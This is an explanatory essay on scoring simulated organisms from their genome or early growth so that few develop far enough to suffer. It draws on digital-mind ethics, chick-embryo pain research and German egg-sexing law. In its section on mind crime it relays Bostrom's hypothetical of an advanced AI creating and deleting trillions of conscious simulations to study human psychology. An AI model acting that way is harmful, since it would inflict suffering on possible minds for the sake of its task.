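# Evaluating simulated organisms before they can become sentient

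## Why simulated evolution could create many short-lived minds, and what early evaluation would change

Simulated evolution breeds digital organisms on a computer over many generations, keeping those that do well and discarding the rest. Engineers use it to search for designs, biologists use it to study how evolution works, and some researchers have hoped that it would lead to artificial intelligence. If the organisms one day had nervous systems as rich as an animal's, some might be able to suffer, and an evolutionary search would create them in great numbers and discard most of them. One possible safeguard is early evaluation, in which the experimenter scores each candidate from its genome, or from an early stage of its growth, and lets only a few develop far enough that they might feel anything.

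### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of genomes, each a string of numbers or symbols from which the program builds an organism. The organism's body, nervous system and behaviour are its phenotype. The program tests each phenotype, for example by how far it can walk in one simulated minute, and a fitness function turns the result into a number. The program keeps the high scorers as parents and deletes the others (selection). It then copies the parents' genomes with small random changes (mutation), often splicing two genomes together (recombination), to produce the next generation. After hundreds or thousands of generations, the population may contain organisms that no programmer would have thought of.

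A genetic algorithm runs the same loop whatever the problem. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* compares the loop to a standard amplifier circuit in which the engineer only has to add one problem-specific component. In the algorithm, that component is the fitness function. Early evaluation would need to change only this function, by testing organisms earlier in their lives.

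Some artificial-life simulations have no fitness function. The organisms share a world, where they compete for food, mate, and pass their genomes to their offspring. Selection depends on an organism's whole life, so it is much harder to say what an experimenter could score in advance.

Selection of either kind is wasteful. A modest run with 1,000 genomes per generation and 200 generations builds 200,000 organisms, and the experimenter may want only the last few. If the organisms are antenna designs, producing the rest wastes only electricity.

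### Whether a simulated organism could feel anything

*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) defines a sentient being as one with conscious states that feel good or bad to it. A system might conceivably be conscious but not sentient, if its experiences were neither pleasant nor unpleasant. However, the paper considers the idea that a state feels good or bad because it evaluates something. If that is right, many conscious agents would also be sentient, because acting usually involves evaluating actions and situations. An organism bred to find food and avoid damage does a lot of this evaluation.

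According to *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a review of the field, philosophers generally think that a being that can have feelings such as pain has moral status, meaning that others can have obligations towards the being itself.

Evolution can produce at least the outward workings of pain without a programmer designing them. Acerbi and Parisi (2007) ran two simple simulations of this in *The Evolution of Pain*. In the first, organisms received a signal whenever their bodies were damaged, and they evolved to stop looking for food while it lasted, because rest sped up healing and improved survival. In the second, the signal itself evolved, so that damaged bodies came to send it to the nervous system. These results can be explained without supposing that the organisms felt anything. But a damage signal is useful to almost anything with a body to protect, so longer runs with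 larger nervous systems could well produce more elaborate versions of it.

The case for early evaluation assumes that a simulated nervous system could be sentient, which many philosophers dispute. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman adopt this assumption in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) as the substrate-independence thesis, which holds that a silicon processor with the right computational structures and processes could support conscious experience as well as a biological brain can. They explicitly reject the views of John Searle and Ned Block, among others. Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough by itself for a mind, and Block argued in 1981 that a machine could behave intelligently in every respect while only looking up stored answers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* takes digital suffering very seriously,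 but still says it is philosophically controversial to claim that digital minds could suffer.

People who accept the assumption disagree about how simple a sentient program could be. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) suggests that some reinforcement-learning programs of the time may already have been marginally sentient. Bostrom and Shulman hold that any significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation and complexity, but they say it is not obvious whether present AI systems are conscious to some degree. An experimenter who accepts the first view would have to stop rejected candidates much earlier in their growth than one who accepts the second.

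This uncertainty is not a good reason to do nothing. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, imagines two pest exterminators who hear a possible knock from inside a sealed building and start fumigating anyway, because it might have been the wind. Early evaluation makes the work somewhat less efficient and protects nobody if Searle is right, but skipping it could be a very bad mistake if he is wrong.

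### Mind crime and simulated nature

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "mind crime" for moral harm inside a computation. His main example is an advanced AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology, exposes them to various stimuli, and destroys them once they are no longer informative, much as laboratories kill rats at the end of an experiment. Such harm would be easy to overlook because people normally assume that events inside a computer matter only through their effects outside it. The term has since spread, and a 2025 book by Nathan Rourke uses it for the abuse, exploitation and suffering of digital minds in general, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas.

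A later chapter of the same book covers how to give an AI good values. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, lists evolutionary selection as one of several candidate methods, alongside reinforcement learning and coding the values by hand. Bostrom objects that a powerful search may satisfy the formal criterion in a way that nobody wanted. He also thinks mind crime is especially hard to avoid when someone uses evolutionary methods to produce human-like intelligence, at least if the process is to resemble biological evolution. To illustrate the suffering in nature, he quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins on the thousands of animals that are eaten alive, starve or succumb to parasites in any given minute. He adds that some 150,000 people die every day, and remarks that no ethics board would approve nature's experiments.

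That last condition matters because early evaluation is meant to make the process less like biological evolution. In a note to the passage, Bostrom remarks that a method that reached the same goal easily and spared the many innocent victims would seem morally preferable. He thinks much depends on how good or bad the lives of sentient simulations would be, and he does not hold that creating them is always wrong.

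Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, came to a similar worry by thinking about wild animals. *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2015) argues that suffering plausibly outweighs happiness in nature, because many species produce tens or hundreds of young at a time and most of these die early, often painfully. A faithful simulation of nature would have the same ratio of births to early deaths. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Tomasik imagines a superintelligence that simulates evolution on many kinds of planets to learn what sorts of extraterrestrials exist. Scientists might run even more simulations to explore organisms that could have existed but never did. In *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* (2014), he adds that people might want to explore past landscapes or fight monsters in a game, and biologists might want to watch evolution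 at large scale. To make the animals realistic, people might give them lifelike digital brains, and the animals would then consciously suffer when eaten.

Nobody has a good way to put probabilities on these scenarios, but others take them seriously. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists detailed simulations of evolution among the possible sources of "incidental s-risks", its term for suffering on a cosmic scale that arises as a by-product of some other goal. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* uses the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's phrase "suffering explosion" for what could happen if people mass-produced artificial agents without a reliable way to tell whether those agents suffer.

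Bostrom's worry about searches for intelligence and Tomasik's about simulated wildernesses call for different remedies. In a search for intelligence, most candidates die because they are no longer useful to the search, and an experimenter who could recognise the failures sooner would not have to grow them. In a simulated wilderness, young animals die because they do in the wild. A biologist who wants to study infant mortality, or a visitor who wants a convincing forest, needs those deaths to happen, so early scoring would spoil the simulation. Early evaluation therefore mainly suits cases where someone wants only the end product of evolution.

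### What it would take to replay evolution

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) roughly estimated the computing power needed to repeat the evolution of nervous systems. They started with insects, which dominate animal life on land. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, they would have 10^24 neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to include small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans add very little to this total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

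The next step is the cost of simulating one neuron. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS (floating-point operations per second, the usual measure of computing speed). The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behaviour of a real cell, takes 1.2 million. More detailed models cost another three or four orders of magnitude, while models that treat groups of neurons as a unit cost two or three orders less than the simplest. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year of computing multiplies everything by 10^9:

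required FLOPS = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOPS per neuron

Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper figure follows from the inputs, but the lower one looks about a thousand times too small, since even the least demanding neuron model they mention would give 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 reached 10^16 FLOPS. They judged that even a century of continued growth at the pace of Moore's law would not close the gap, and that conclusion holds with either lower figure.

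A clever engineer would not need to replay all of evolution. Much of natural selection acts on traits that have little to do with intelligence, such as those involved in the arms race between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding this waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they know of no good basis for choosing among these figures. The exact figure hardly matters for the moral question, because even a simulation a trillion times smaller than the Earth's insect population would contain ten million insect-like organisms at any moment.

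The same paper points to the main obstacle to early evaluation. Running the fitness function typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, and Shulman and Bostrom think that a fitness function for intelligence would plausibly have to simulate brain development, learning and cognition. A brain's merit depends on what it does once it has grown and learned, and a genome may give little sign of that in advance. If a candidate's merit shows only in a mature, learning brain, the experimenter has to build a brain that might suffer in order to evaluate it.

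They also suggest that a fitness function could plausibly test an organism's competence in far fewer operations than a lifetime of brain activity would take. This would lower the computing bill but do much less for the organisms, because even a short test requires a working brain. A developer with a fixed budget might even use the savings to run more tests, creating more minds with shorter lives. Early evaluation needs a test that ends before a certain stage of development, however long the test takes.

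### Scoring candidates before they mature

Applied to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, the proposal has five steps.

1. Generate a new batch of genomes by mutation and recombination, as usual.
2. Give each candidate an early score, based on the genome or on a stage of growth before the cut-off. The cut-off is the point in development by which the program must have scored a candidate and, if it rejects it, stopped it. It has to come before the first structures or functions that make sentience a realistic possibility.
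3. Discard most of the batch at that point.
4. Grow the few remaining candidates to maturity and measure their mature fitness, meaning how well the adult organism actually performs. Grow a small random sample of the rejected ones too, as a full-life audit.
5. Use the adults' results to choose the parents of the next batch and to correct the early score.

The audit in step 4 is needed because an experimenter who grew only the favourites would never find out what the early score had missed. Its moral drawback is that each audited reject is one more organism that might suffer. How well the procedure works depends on the predictive correlation, which is the correlation across candidates between early score and mature fitness. If this correlation is near zero, step 3 discards candidates almost at random.

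The proposal has three variants, which differ in what the program uses for the early score. In the most cautious variant, it uses only the genome. No organism develops that could feel anything, but the program must then predict an adult's performance from a string of symbols, presumably with a statistical model fitted to genomes whose adults it has already measured.

A second variant grows each candidate to an embryo-like stage and scores the embryo. This requires a developmental encoding, a genome whose rules build the organism gradually over simulated time, because a program that assembles the adult in one step has no embryo to inspect. Such embryos can be very simple; researchers have evolved virtual ones that consist of a single row of cells, each with a number for its position. An embryo ought to reveal more about the adult than the genome does, and more still as it grows, but growth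 also brings it closer to the cut-off.

The remaining variant filters candidates in several stages. It first screens the genome, which takes little computation, then checks the young embryo, and perhaps checks again just before the cut-off. Only candidates that pass one stage go on to the next, so fewer of them need the more demanding checks. But mistakes accumulate. If each of three filters keeps 90 per cent of the candidates that are actually good, and their errors are independent, about 73 per cent of those candidates pass all three.

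Nobody seems to have proposed the full procedure as a measure against suffering, but parts of it have precedents. Bostrom suggests that something like the "three Rs" of animal research might guide work on some digital creatures. These are to replace animals where other methods exist, reduce the number used, and refine procedures so that they hurt less. Early evaluation would mostly be a form of reduction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has asked for a "nonperson predicate", a test that certifies some programs as definitely not persons and returns "don't know" for all others. A well-placed cut-off would do a similar job for growing organisms, with sentience instead of personhood. *Averting suffering with sentience throttlers (proposal)*, an unfinished online sketch, proposes limiting sentience itself instead of changing when the test happens. Its author was surprised to find no existing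 literature on that idea either.

Suppose again that a run has 1,000 genomes and 200 generations, but in each generation the program grows only the 20 candidates with the best early scores and 10 randomly chosen rejects. The run then produces 6,000 mature organisms instead of 200,000. An imperfect early score will slow the search, but the run could take thirty times as many generations and still grow fewer organisms than it would without early evaluation.

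Most of that saving disappears if the developer uses the freed computing power for a bigger search. Suppose an early score takes a hundredth of the computing power needed to grow an adult, and 3 per cent of candidates go on to maturity. The computing power that used to grow 1,000 adults per generation can now score 25,000 candidates and grow 750 of them, so the number of possible minds falls by only a quarter. A developer who adopts early evaluation to prevent suffering would therefore also need to limit how many organisms may grow up.

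## Which capacities matter, and where a cut-off could be drawn

Nobody can observe sentience directly, even in a hatched chick, so any cut-off has to rely on markers, meaning features of the body or behaviour that tend to accompany sentience. Different markers indicate different capacities, and in the chick the choice of marker can move the cut-off by two weeks in a three-week incubation.

### Nociception, pain, awareness and sentience

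In nociception, nerve cells detect damage or the threat of damage, and the nervous system passes the signal on. Pain is an unpleasant experience that nociception usually triggers. Under general anaesthesia, nociception can occur without pain. For example, if a patient's blood pressure jumps when the surgeon makes a cut, the nervous system has responded to the cut even though the patient doesn't feel it. *Nociception in Chicken Embryos, Part I* (Weiss, Saller and colleagues, 2023) describes measurements of such responses as the gold standard for detecting nociception under anaesthesia.

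Awareness means being conscious of anything at all. A person in dreamless sleep lacks it, although their brain has everything it needs to be aware. Sentience is awareness with good or bad feelings. These feelings include hunger and fear as well as pain, so an organism with no damage sensors might still be sentient.

Damage-sensing nerve cells and withdrawal reflexes are evidence only of nociception, since a reflex signal can travel through the spinal cord and back to the muscle without reaching the brain. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, can show whether a brain is working and sometimes whether the animal is awake. This gives some evidence about awareness, but no one can identify a feeling from an EEG.

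Better evidence comes from what an animal does with a damage signal. In 2021 the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues at the London School of Economics reviewed the evidence for sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives for the British government, using eight criteria. Four concern the nervous system and its chemistry: damage-sensing cells, brain regions that combine information from several sources, connections between those cells and regions, and responses to injury that change under anaesthetics or painkillers. The other four concern behaviour: weighing harm against other needs, tending a wound, learning to avoid what caused harm, and seeking pain relief when injured.

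Hermit crabs, for example, leave their shells after an electric shock, but less readily if the shell is good. A simple reflex would not take the quality of the shell into account. An engineer could still build a robot that makes the same trade-off and presumably feels nothing, so Birch's group looked at how many criteria an animal met rather than treating any single one as proof.

### Limits by age, structure or function

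An age limit, such as "before day 13", is the easiest cut-off to follow and enforce. It works only if all members of a species develop on roughly the same schedule and somebody has already studied that schedule using other markers.

A structural limit could be based on the number of neurons or on their connections. Neurons are easy to count in a simulation, but their number is a poor guide to sentience. The cerebellum holds about four fifths of the human brain's neurons, yet a few people born without one are conscious. Connections are more informative, and a limit based on them would stop growth before any path links damage sensors to a region that combines several senses. A functional limit would stop growth before the organism can learn from harm or weigh it against something else.

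These limits give different answers for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The adult has only 302 neurons, so almost any limit on neuron numbers would let an experimenter grow it freely. Yet it has nerve cells that respond to harmful chemicals and rough touch, and these connect to neurons that also receive other signals. It learns to avoid the smell of bacteria that have made it ill. It will also cross a concentrated sugar solution that it normally avoids to reach the smell of food, and does so more readily when hungry. A functional limit would therefore protect the worm, which implies that even a few hundred simulated neurons may be too many. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to require more than learning and trade-offs. An age limit does not help, because it assumes that the adult is sentient.

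A ten-day chick embryo has neurons, connections and reflexes, but not yet the sustained brain activity of a hatched chick. A limit based on connections might already have stopped its growth, while one based on learning or trade-offs would not have. If feelings depend on coordinated activity across the brain, the limit based on connections would stop growth several days earlier than necessary. That caution may be justified, because a brain cannot coordinate its parts before they are connected.

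The last hard case has no natural equivalent. A program could assemble an adult network of a million neurons and save it as a file but never run it, so that the structure is complete but no signal ever passes through it. Most people who think a simulation could be sentient attribute the sentience to the computation, which would mean the file is not sentient, but a structural limit would still forbid it.

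An experimenter might learn a good deal by inspecting a simulated network without ever running it. But real brains use their own electrical activity to adjust their wiring, so a simulation that copied this process would have to run the network to grow it.

### Experiments on chick embryos

Biologists know more about the onset of these capacities in the chick than in most animals, largely because of the egg industry. Males of laying breeds lay no eggs and gain weight slowly, so hatcheries usually kill them within hours of hatching. The title of Orzechowski (2026), *Nearly Eight Billion Per Year And Counting*, gives the scale of the practice. Killing the males inside the egg would spare them suffering, provided it is done before the embryos can suffer.

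A hen's egg takes 21 days to hatch. Mace and Knight (2025) reviewed 21 studies relevant to when suffering becomes possible in *Development of the capacity to suffer in embryos and chicks*. They found broad agreement that suffering is nearly impossible before day 7, when the first connections between nerve cells are complete. Eleven of the studies stated or implied a starting point, and nine of these put it at day 18 or earlier. The most common starting point was day 15, and the earliest was day 13.

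The agreement is less firm than the count suggests, because three of the nine studies come from one project at the Technical University of Munich, and Mace and Knight gave none of the 21 studies their top rating for reliability. Still, the Munich project is the most direct attempt to answer the question, because it compared brain activity, blood pressure and movement in the same breed.

In *Nociception in Chicken Embryos, Part II*, Kollmansperger, Anders and colleagues (2023) recorded brain activity in 361 embryos between days 7 and 19. They opened the eggs and placed gold electrodes over the embryos' brains. Clear activity began on day 13, when the power of the slow brain waves rose more than a hundredfold (over 20 decibels). A smaller rise occurred between days 10 and 11. Earlier studies had put the first activity on day 11, 12 or 13.

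The team also applied electric shocks and repeated pulses of heat at 51°C, but found no clear response in the EEG, even on day 19. They caution that other parts of the brain may have responded, or that the stress of the experiment may have masked the signal. The brain starts to show sustained activity on day 13, but this experiment did not show it processing a harmful stimulus.

Weiss and colleagues measured blood pressure through a catheter in an artery. They pinched the base of the beak with a surgical clamp and compared the effect with that of a light touch. From day 16, the pinch raised blood pressure significantly more than the touch did. On day 18, the average rise was 15.5 per cent for the pinch and 1.3 per cent for the touch. Injecting the local anaesthetic lidocaine cut the response to the pinch to 5 per cent.

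Lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, blocks nerves where it is injected, so it would weaken an unconscious reflex as well as conscious pain. The lidocaine result is good evidence that the rise in blood pressure began with damage signals from the beak, but it does not show that the embryo felt them. The younger groups were small, with six embryos on day 9 and three on day 7, so the lack of a significant response at those ages is weak evidence that there was no response.

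In *Nociception in Chicken Embryos, Part III*, Süß, Werner and colleagues (2023) filmed embryos and tracked their movements with software. From day 15 onwards, the beak moved more after a pinch than after a touch. Lidocaine did not reduce this movement on day 18, so the movement is harder to interpret than the change in blood pressure. The head also moved more after a pinch on day 13, but the difference was not consistent on the following days, and the team did not treat it as the start of nociception.

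| Day | What researchers observed | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | First sensory nerve fibres | Part of the wiring for nociception |
| 7 | First complete connections between nerve cells; reflex response to a needle prick | Simple reflexes |
| 13 | Sustained EEG activity | A working forebrain |
| 15 | More beak movement after a pinch than after a touch | Nociception |
| 16 | A larger rise in blood pressure after a pinch than after a touch | Nociception |
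| 17 | First coordinated movements | More mature control of the body |
| 18 | Smaller rise in blood pressure under lidocaine | Damage signals from the beak cause the rise |

### Why the same data support different days

People could accept every measurement in the table and still place the cut-off anywhere from day 7 to hatching, partly because they care about different capacities, and partly because some ask for proof that the embryo can suffer while others ask for proof that it cannot.

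A limit at day 7 suits people who want to rule out suffering on anatomical grounds, since a nervous system without working connections cannot carry damage signals to the brain. The FLI, Germany's federal research institute for animal health, held that the capacity for pain develops continuously after day 7 and that the data were insufficient to identify the day it starts. If that is right, setting any later limit involves some guesswork.

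A cut-off at day 13 fits the view that pain needs an active forebrain. However, electrodes on the surface of the brain record little of what happens in its deeper parts, and some neuroscientists, including Bjorn Merker, have argued that the upper brainstem can support basic feelings without a cortex. On their view, a quiet forebrain on day 12 is less reassuring.

A cut-off at day 15 or 16 suits those who look for a response to harm in the embryo. This standard is stricter in requiring an observed response, which the EEG study did not provide, but looser in accepting evidence of nociception, which can occur without any awareness.

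The latest date comes from a 2007 review by David Mellor and Tamara Diesch, which Mace and Knight treat as one of two outliers. Mellor and Diesch accepted that a chick's brain might be able to support awareness from about day 17, but argued that the EEG indicates a sleep-like unconsciousness until hatching and possibly a little beyond. They argued that substances such as adenosine, which dampens brain activity, keep the embryo in this state. *When do Mammalian Young Become Sentient* (Mellor et al., 2010) similarly concluded that consciousness appears only after birth in every mammalian species examined so far.

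The Munich recordings are consistent with this, since Mellor and Diesch would expect an embryo to show no brain response to heat on day 19. But Kollmansperger and colleagues consider it unknown whether the embryo's slow waves correspond to sleep, and Mellor and Diesch conceded that nobody had measured adenosine levels in chick embryos. Their case also depends on the embryo staying unconscious whatever happens to it. Pain wakes a sleeping adult and might wake a late embryo, so day 17 is the safer limit even for someone convinced by their account of normal development.

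The dates are uncertain by about a day. The Munich team counted the first day in the incubator as day 0, but some older papers do not state whether they start at day 0 or day 1. Different breeds may also develop at slightly different speeds.

### Sexing eggs before the embryo can feel

Germany has based a legal cut-off on this research. It has banned the killing of newly hatched chicks since January 2022. Before that, hatcheries killed about 45 million male chicks a year, according to the federal agriculture ministry's page *Phasing-out of chick culling*. Many hatcheries now identify an embryo's sex in the egg and stop incubating the males.

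The 2021 law that introduced the ban also set a limit for embryos. From 2024, hatcheries were to stop killing them after a sexing test from day 7 onwards. Parliament changed the limit before it took effect. The new wording, given in the Bundestag agriculture committee's report *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Ernährung und Landwirtschaft* (2023), bans killing an embryo during or after a sexing test from the 13th day of incubation. Germany's consumer advice centres, the Verbraucherzentralen, confirm that this rule has applied since 1 January 2024.

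The government's reasoning seemed cautious. It told the committee that the older limit rested on studies of other species, and that new studies had found the first brain activity in chicks on day 13 and certain pain on day 15. It called the days between a "grey zone" and therefore chose day 12 as the last permissible day. As in 2021, the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to kill the embryo, but the decisive marker changed from the first nerve connections to the first EEG activity.

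Lawmakers stated the finding more confidently than the researchers did. *Pain sensitivity in chicken embryos* (2023), Innovate Animal Ag's English translation of the research summary, reports the Munich team's conclusion that the brain is "highly unlikely" to process pain up to day 12. In the committee's report, the brain measurements support the assumption that pain is not possible until then. The "certain pain" at day 15 is likewise an inference from beak movement. The German Animal Welfare Federation objected that the coalition was using a single study to justify killing embryos up to day 13.

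The change also suited the hatcheries. A common sexing method draws fluid from the egg on day 8 or 9 and tests it for hormones. The original limit would have made that method useless in Germany, while the new one allowed it with several days to spare. Whoever sets a cut-off for simulated organisms would be similarly tempted to choose a later one, because later tests usually work better.

An earlier test would avoid the dispute. *Geschlechterfrüherkennung bei Hühnern* (2017) describes one that shines light on the embryo's blood vessels on day 4 and analyses the light that returns. It was fairly accurate in the laboratory, but it required opening the shell, and some embryos died as a result. *Canadian firms launch world's earliest in-ovo egg sexing system* (The Poultry Site, July 2026) reports on a system that also works from day 4 but leaves the egg intact. Three companies planned to bring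 it to market in late 2026 or early 2027. Day 4 is earlier than every limit proposed in this debate, so a hatchery using the system would not need to know whether Mace and Knight or Mellor and Diesch are right.

In-ovo sexing is the closest existing practice to early evaluation. A hatchery grows a large batch of embryos, tests them at an early stage, discards about half and lets the others mature. But the hatchery has a much easier prediction to make, because a chick's sex is fixed by the time of fertilisation. Females have a Z and a W chromosome, and males have two Zs. Süß and colleagues, for instance, identified the sex of their day-9 embryos from DNA alone.

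An embryo's mature fitness is not yet determined at four days, because it depends on later growth and learning. A hatchery could not use in-ovo sexing to identify the hens that would lay the most eggs. In-ovo sexing shows that people can run a large selection process with an early cut-off, but it gives no reason to expect an early score to predict fitness.

### Stage limits in animal-research law

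Laws on animal experiments also have to specify when protection begins, and most of them use a fraction of development. The European Union's 2010 directive on animals in research protects mammalian foetuses from the last third of their normal development. It protects other vertebrates once they can feed independently, which for a zebrafish is about five days after fertilisation. It does not cover chick embryos, and Weiss and colleagues point out that European rules even count experiments on them as a replacement for animal experiments, the first of the "three Rs".

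British law goes further and protects mammals, birds and reptiles once two thirds of gestation or incubation have passed, which is around day 14 for a chick. So on day 15, a German hatchery cannot legally kill a chick embryo after a sexing test, a scientist in Britain needs a licence to experiment on one, and a scientist elsewhere in Europe might not need permission under the EU directive. Mace and Knight want Britain to move its limit to day 13.

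A fraction of gestation is a convenient cut-off because one rule can cover many species, but species mature at different relative speeds. RSPCA Australia's *At what stage of development do animals become sentient?* cites guidelines from the state of Victoria that consider pain possible from 60 per cent of gestation in guinea pigs and rabbits, somewhat before the last third begins. Independent feeding is a better cut-off for animals with very different timetables because it depends on what the young animal can do, but it is only loosely connected with the capacity to feel.

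The EU and British rules also apply to procedures on younger embryos if the animal will live past the protected stage and is likely to suffer then as a result. Early evaluation could copy this provision directly, because damaging a simulated embryo before the cut-off can still cause harm later if the experimenter lets it grow up.

### One-sided tests and precaution

A legal limit classes every embryo as either protected or unprotected, whereas the nonperson predicate that Yudkowsky asked for also allows the answer "unknown". *Nonperson Predicates* describes an AI that tries to predict people by building ever more accurate models of them. Some models might be detailed enough to be people, and the AI might create trillions and delete each one once the evidence ruled it out. An evolutionary search creates and discards candidates in much the same way.

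The predicate returns 1 for every person and either 1 or 0 for anything else, so a 0 means that something is not a person and a 1 means "unknown". It may return 1 for any number of things that are not people, as long as it never returns 0 for a person.

This makes the problem easier, because certifying that a pocket calculator is not a person doesn't require a full theory of consciousness. Yudkowsky hopes that simple predicates could quickly approve most of the models an AI needs. Several predicates can be used together, with a model cleared if any one of them returns 0. But each added predicate can also increase the risk of wrongly clearing a person. If ten predicates each wrongly clear 1 per cent of persons, and their errors are independent, together they clear almost 10 per cent. Yudkowsky admits that he has no non-trivial predicate.

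A commenter on the essay suggests that the AI could still study a forbidden model's abstract mathematical properties, provided that it did not simulate the model in any detail and that the method of study itself passed the predicate. For evolved organisms, this means that an experimenter could measure the wiring of a stored network, but could not avoid the problem by calculating step by step what the network would do, because that would amount to running it.

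A strict test for sentience would return 0 for a chick embryo before day 7 and "unknown" afterwards. It might return "unknown" for the adult worm too.

In a 2017 article, Birch argued that scientific uncertainty about whether an animal is sentient should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. He proposed that the law should protect a whole order of animals once sound experiments have found at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one of its species. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he extended the idea to embryos, brain tissue grown in laboratories, and AI. He calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence suggests a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. He argues that precautions for candidates should be proportionate to the risk and that ordinary citizens should help decide what is proportionate.

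Yudkowsky's rule forbids an experiment until someone has ruled sentience out, while Birch's requires precautions once there is some positive evidence of sentience. The two rules give the same result for a three-day chick embryo and for a hatched chick, but can differ for the stages in between. A ten-day embryo has reflexes but no sustained EEG activity, so someone following Birch's rule could reasonably permit an experiment that Yudkowsky's would forbid.

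For simulated organisms, the predicate seems the better model. Birch's approach relies on experiments on the creature in question or its relatives, and no such experiments exist for a newly evolved organism. Without evidence in either direction, a rule that requires positive evidence before restricting anything would permit everything. Proportionality still matters, because the strictest predicate would forbid nearly all nervous systems and leave little to evolve. Markers can't settle how bad a mistake in each direction would be, because that is a moral question.

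### Simulated bodies that develop in a different order

Of the three kinds of limit, age carries over worst from animals to simulated organisms. A chick always forms sensory fibres before it has a working forebrain, which makes "day 12" a meaningful limit. Depending on its growth rules, a simulated organism might build a central network first and attach the senses last, or complete the whole nervous system in a single step. Mutations can also change the timing, so a limit of 500 growth steps that was safe for the first generation may be too late for its descendants. Selection for impressive embryos might favour such mutations.

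Functional markers carry over better, but testing every candidate for them would defeat the purpose, because an organism can only show that it learns from harm if it is developed enough to learn and someone harms it. The Munich team heated, shocked or pinched embryos to find out when they could feel these stimuli. An experimenter could run similar tests once, on a few simulated organisms of increasing complexity, to find the simplest structure that supports learning or trade-offs, and then set the limit for everyone else well below it.

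Structural limits are easier to check in a simulation than in an embryo, because the program has a complete record of every neuron and connection in every candidate. At each growth step, it can check whether a path leads from the damage sensors to a part of the network that also receives other signals and influences behaviour.

Such a check can only detect what its author thought to look for. Acerbi and Parisi's organisms evolved a damage signal that no programmer had labelled as pain. Other organisms might evolve similar signals for falling energy or the loss of a companion. A careful check would therefore test for more general features, such as loops that keep information over time or signals that change what the organism learns. Because these features are general, the check would also stop many organisms that feel nothing.

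If the growth rules allow growth without activity, the program can build the network while blocking all signals in it, much as Mellor and Diesch think adenosine keeps the chick's brain asleep. The experimenter could be certain that the block was in place because the program enforces it. The early score could then use the network's wiring from quite a late stage of growth, but not its activity.

If growth does require activity, the safest rule is to stop each candidate just before its network reaches the forbidden structure, whatever its age. Two siblings might then reach the cut-off at different ages, and the program would have less growth to score in the one whose brain formed sooner.

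## What can be read from a genome or an early stage of growth

How much can be scored before the cut-off depends on how the genome describes the organism. A genome can list every connection in the nervous system, hold a formula from which the program computes the whole network at once, or hold rules by which the network grows step by step. Only the third kind produces an embryo that can be examined.

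### Three ways to encode a network

A small network that solves the XOR ("exclusive or") problem shows the difference. It has two sensors and an output neuron that should fire when exactly one sensor is on. One extra neuron between the sensors and the output is enough. Each sensor connects to both neurons with a weight of 1, and the middle neuron connects to the output with a weight of −2. The middle neuron has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both sensors are on, and the output neuron has a threshold of 0.5. The output receives 1 and fires when one sensor is on, but receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and does not fire when both are on.

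A direct encoding lists the network's parts one by one. Leaving the two thresholds aside, the genome here is 1, 1, 1, 1, −2, with one number for each of the five connections. Evolution can adjust each connection separately, but a genome with room for every possible connection among n neurons needs n² numbers, or a million for 1,000 neurons.

An indirect encoding gives rules for generating the parts. Suppose the sensors sit one unit to the left and right of a centre line, and the other two neurons sit on the line. The rule "weight = 3 × the sender's distance from the line − 2" then gives a weight of 1 to every connection from a sensor and −2 to the connection from the middle neuron. Two numbers now specify five connections, but a mutation in either one changes several connections at once.

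Developmental encodings, which grow the organism gradually, are indirect too. L-systems are among the simplest. They are a kind of grammar that the biologist Aristid Lindenmayer introduced in 1968 to describe how plants grow. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (Stuy and Weddington, 2026) gives an example that models a filament of bacteria. At each step, every cell of type A divides into an A and a B, and every B matures into an A. The filament grows from one cell to two, three, five and then eight, and the rules stay the same length however long the filament gets.

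Stuy and Weddington also evolved networks that searched for food in a simulated world. After 1,000 generations, the best networks with L-system genomes collected 3,802 items on average, compared with 1,388 for those with a direct encoding. Each figure comes from eight runs, and four of the direct-encoding runs never became competitive. In further runs, they started with networks generated by an L-system but evolved them under the direct encoding. The results showed that most of the advantage came from mutating the L-system rules throughout evolution, and little from the better starting point.

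It isn't obvious which encoding makes early scoring easier. A short genome gives a statistical model fewer numbers to learn from, but each number affects more of the organism.

### Networks computed in one pass

In a real embryo, each cell's position is roughly indicated by chemical gradients. A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), devised by the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley, uses coordinates instead. It is a small network of mathematical functions, such as a bell curve, which tends to produce symmetry, or a sine wave, which produces repetition. To draw a picture, a program enters the coordinates of each pixel, and the network outputs that pixel's brightness. Researchers have also evolved CPPNs that generate the bodies of simulated robots from coordinates.

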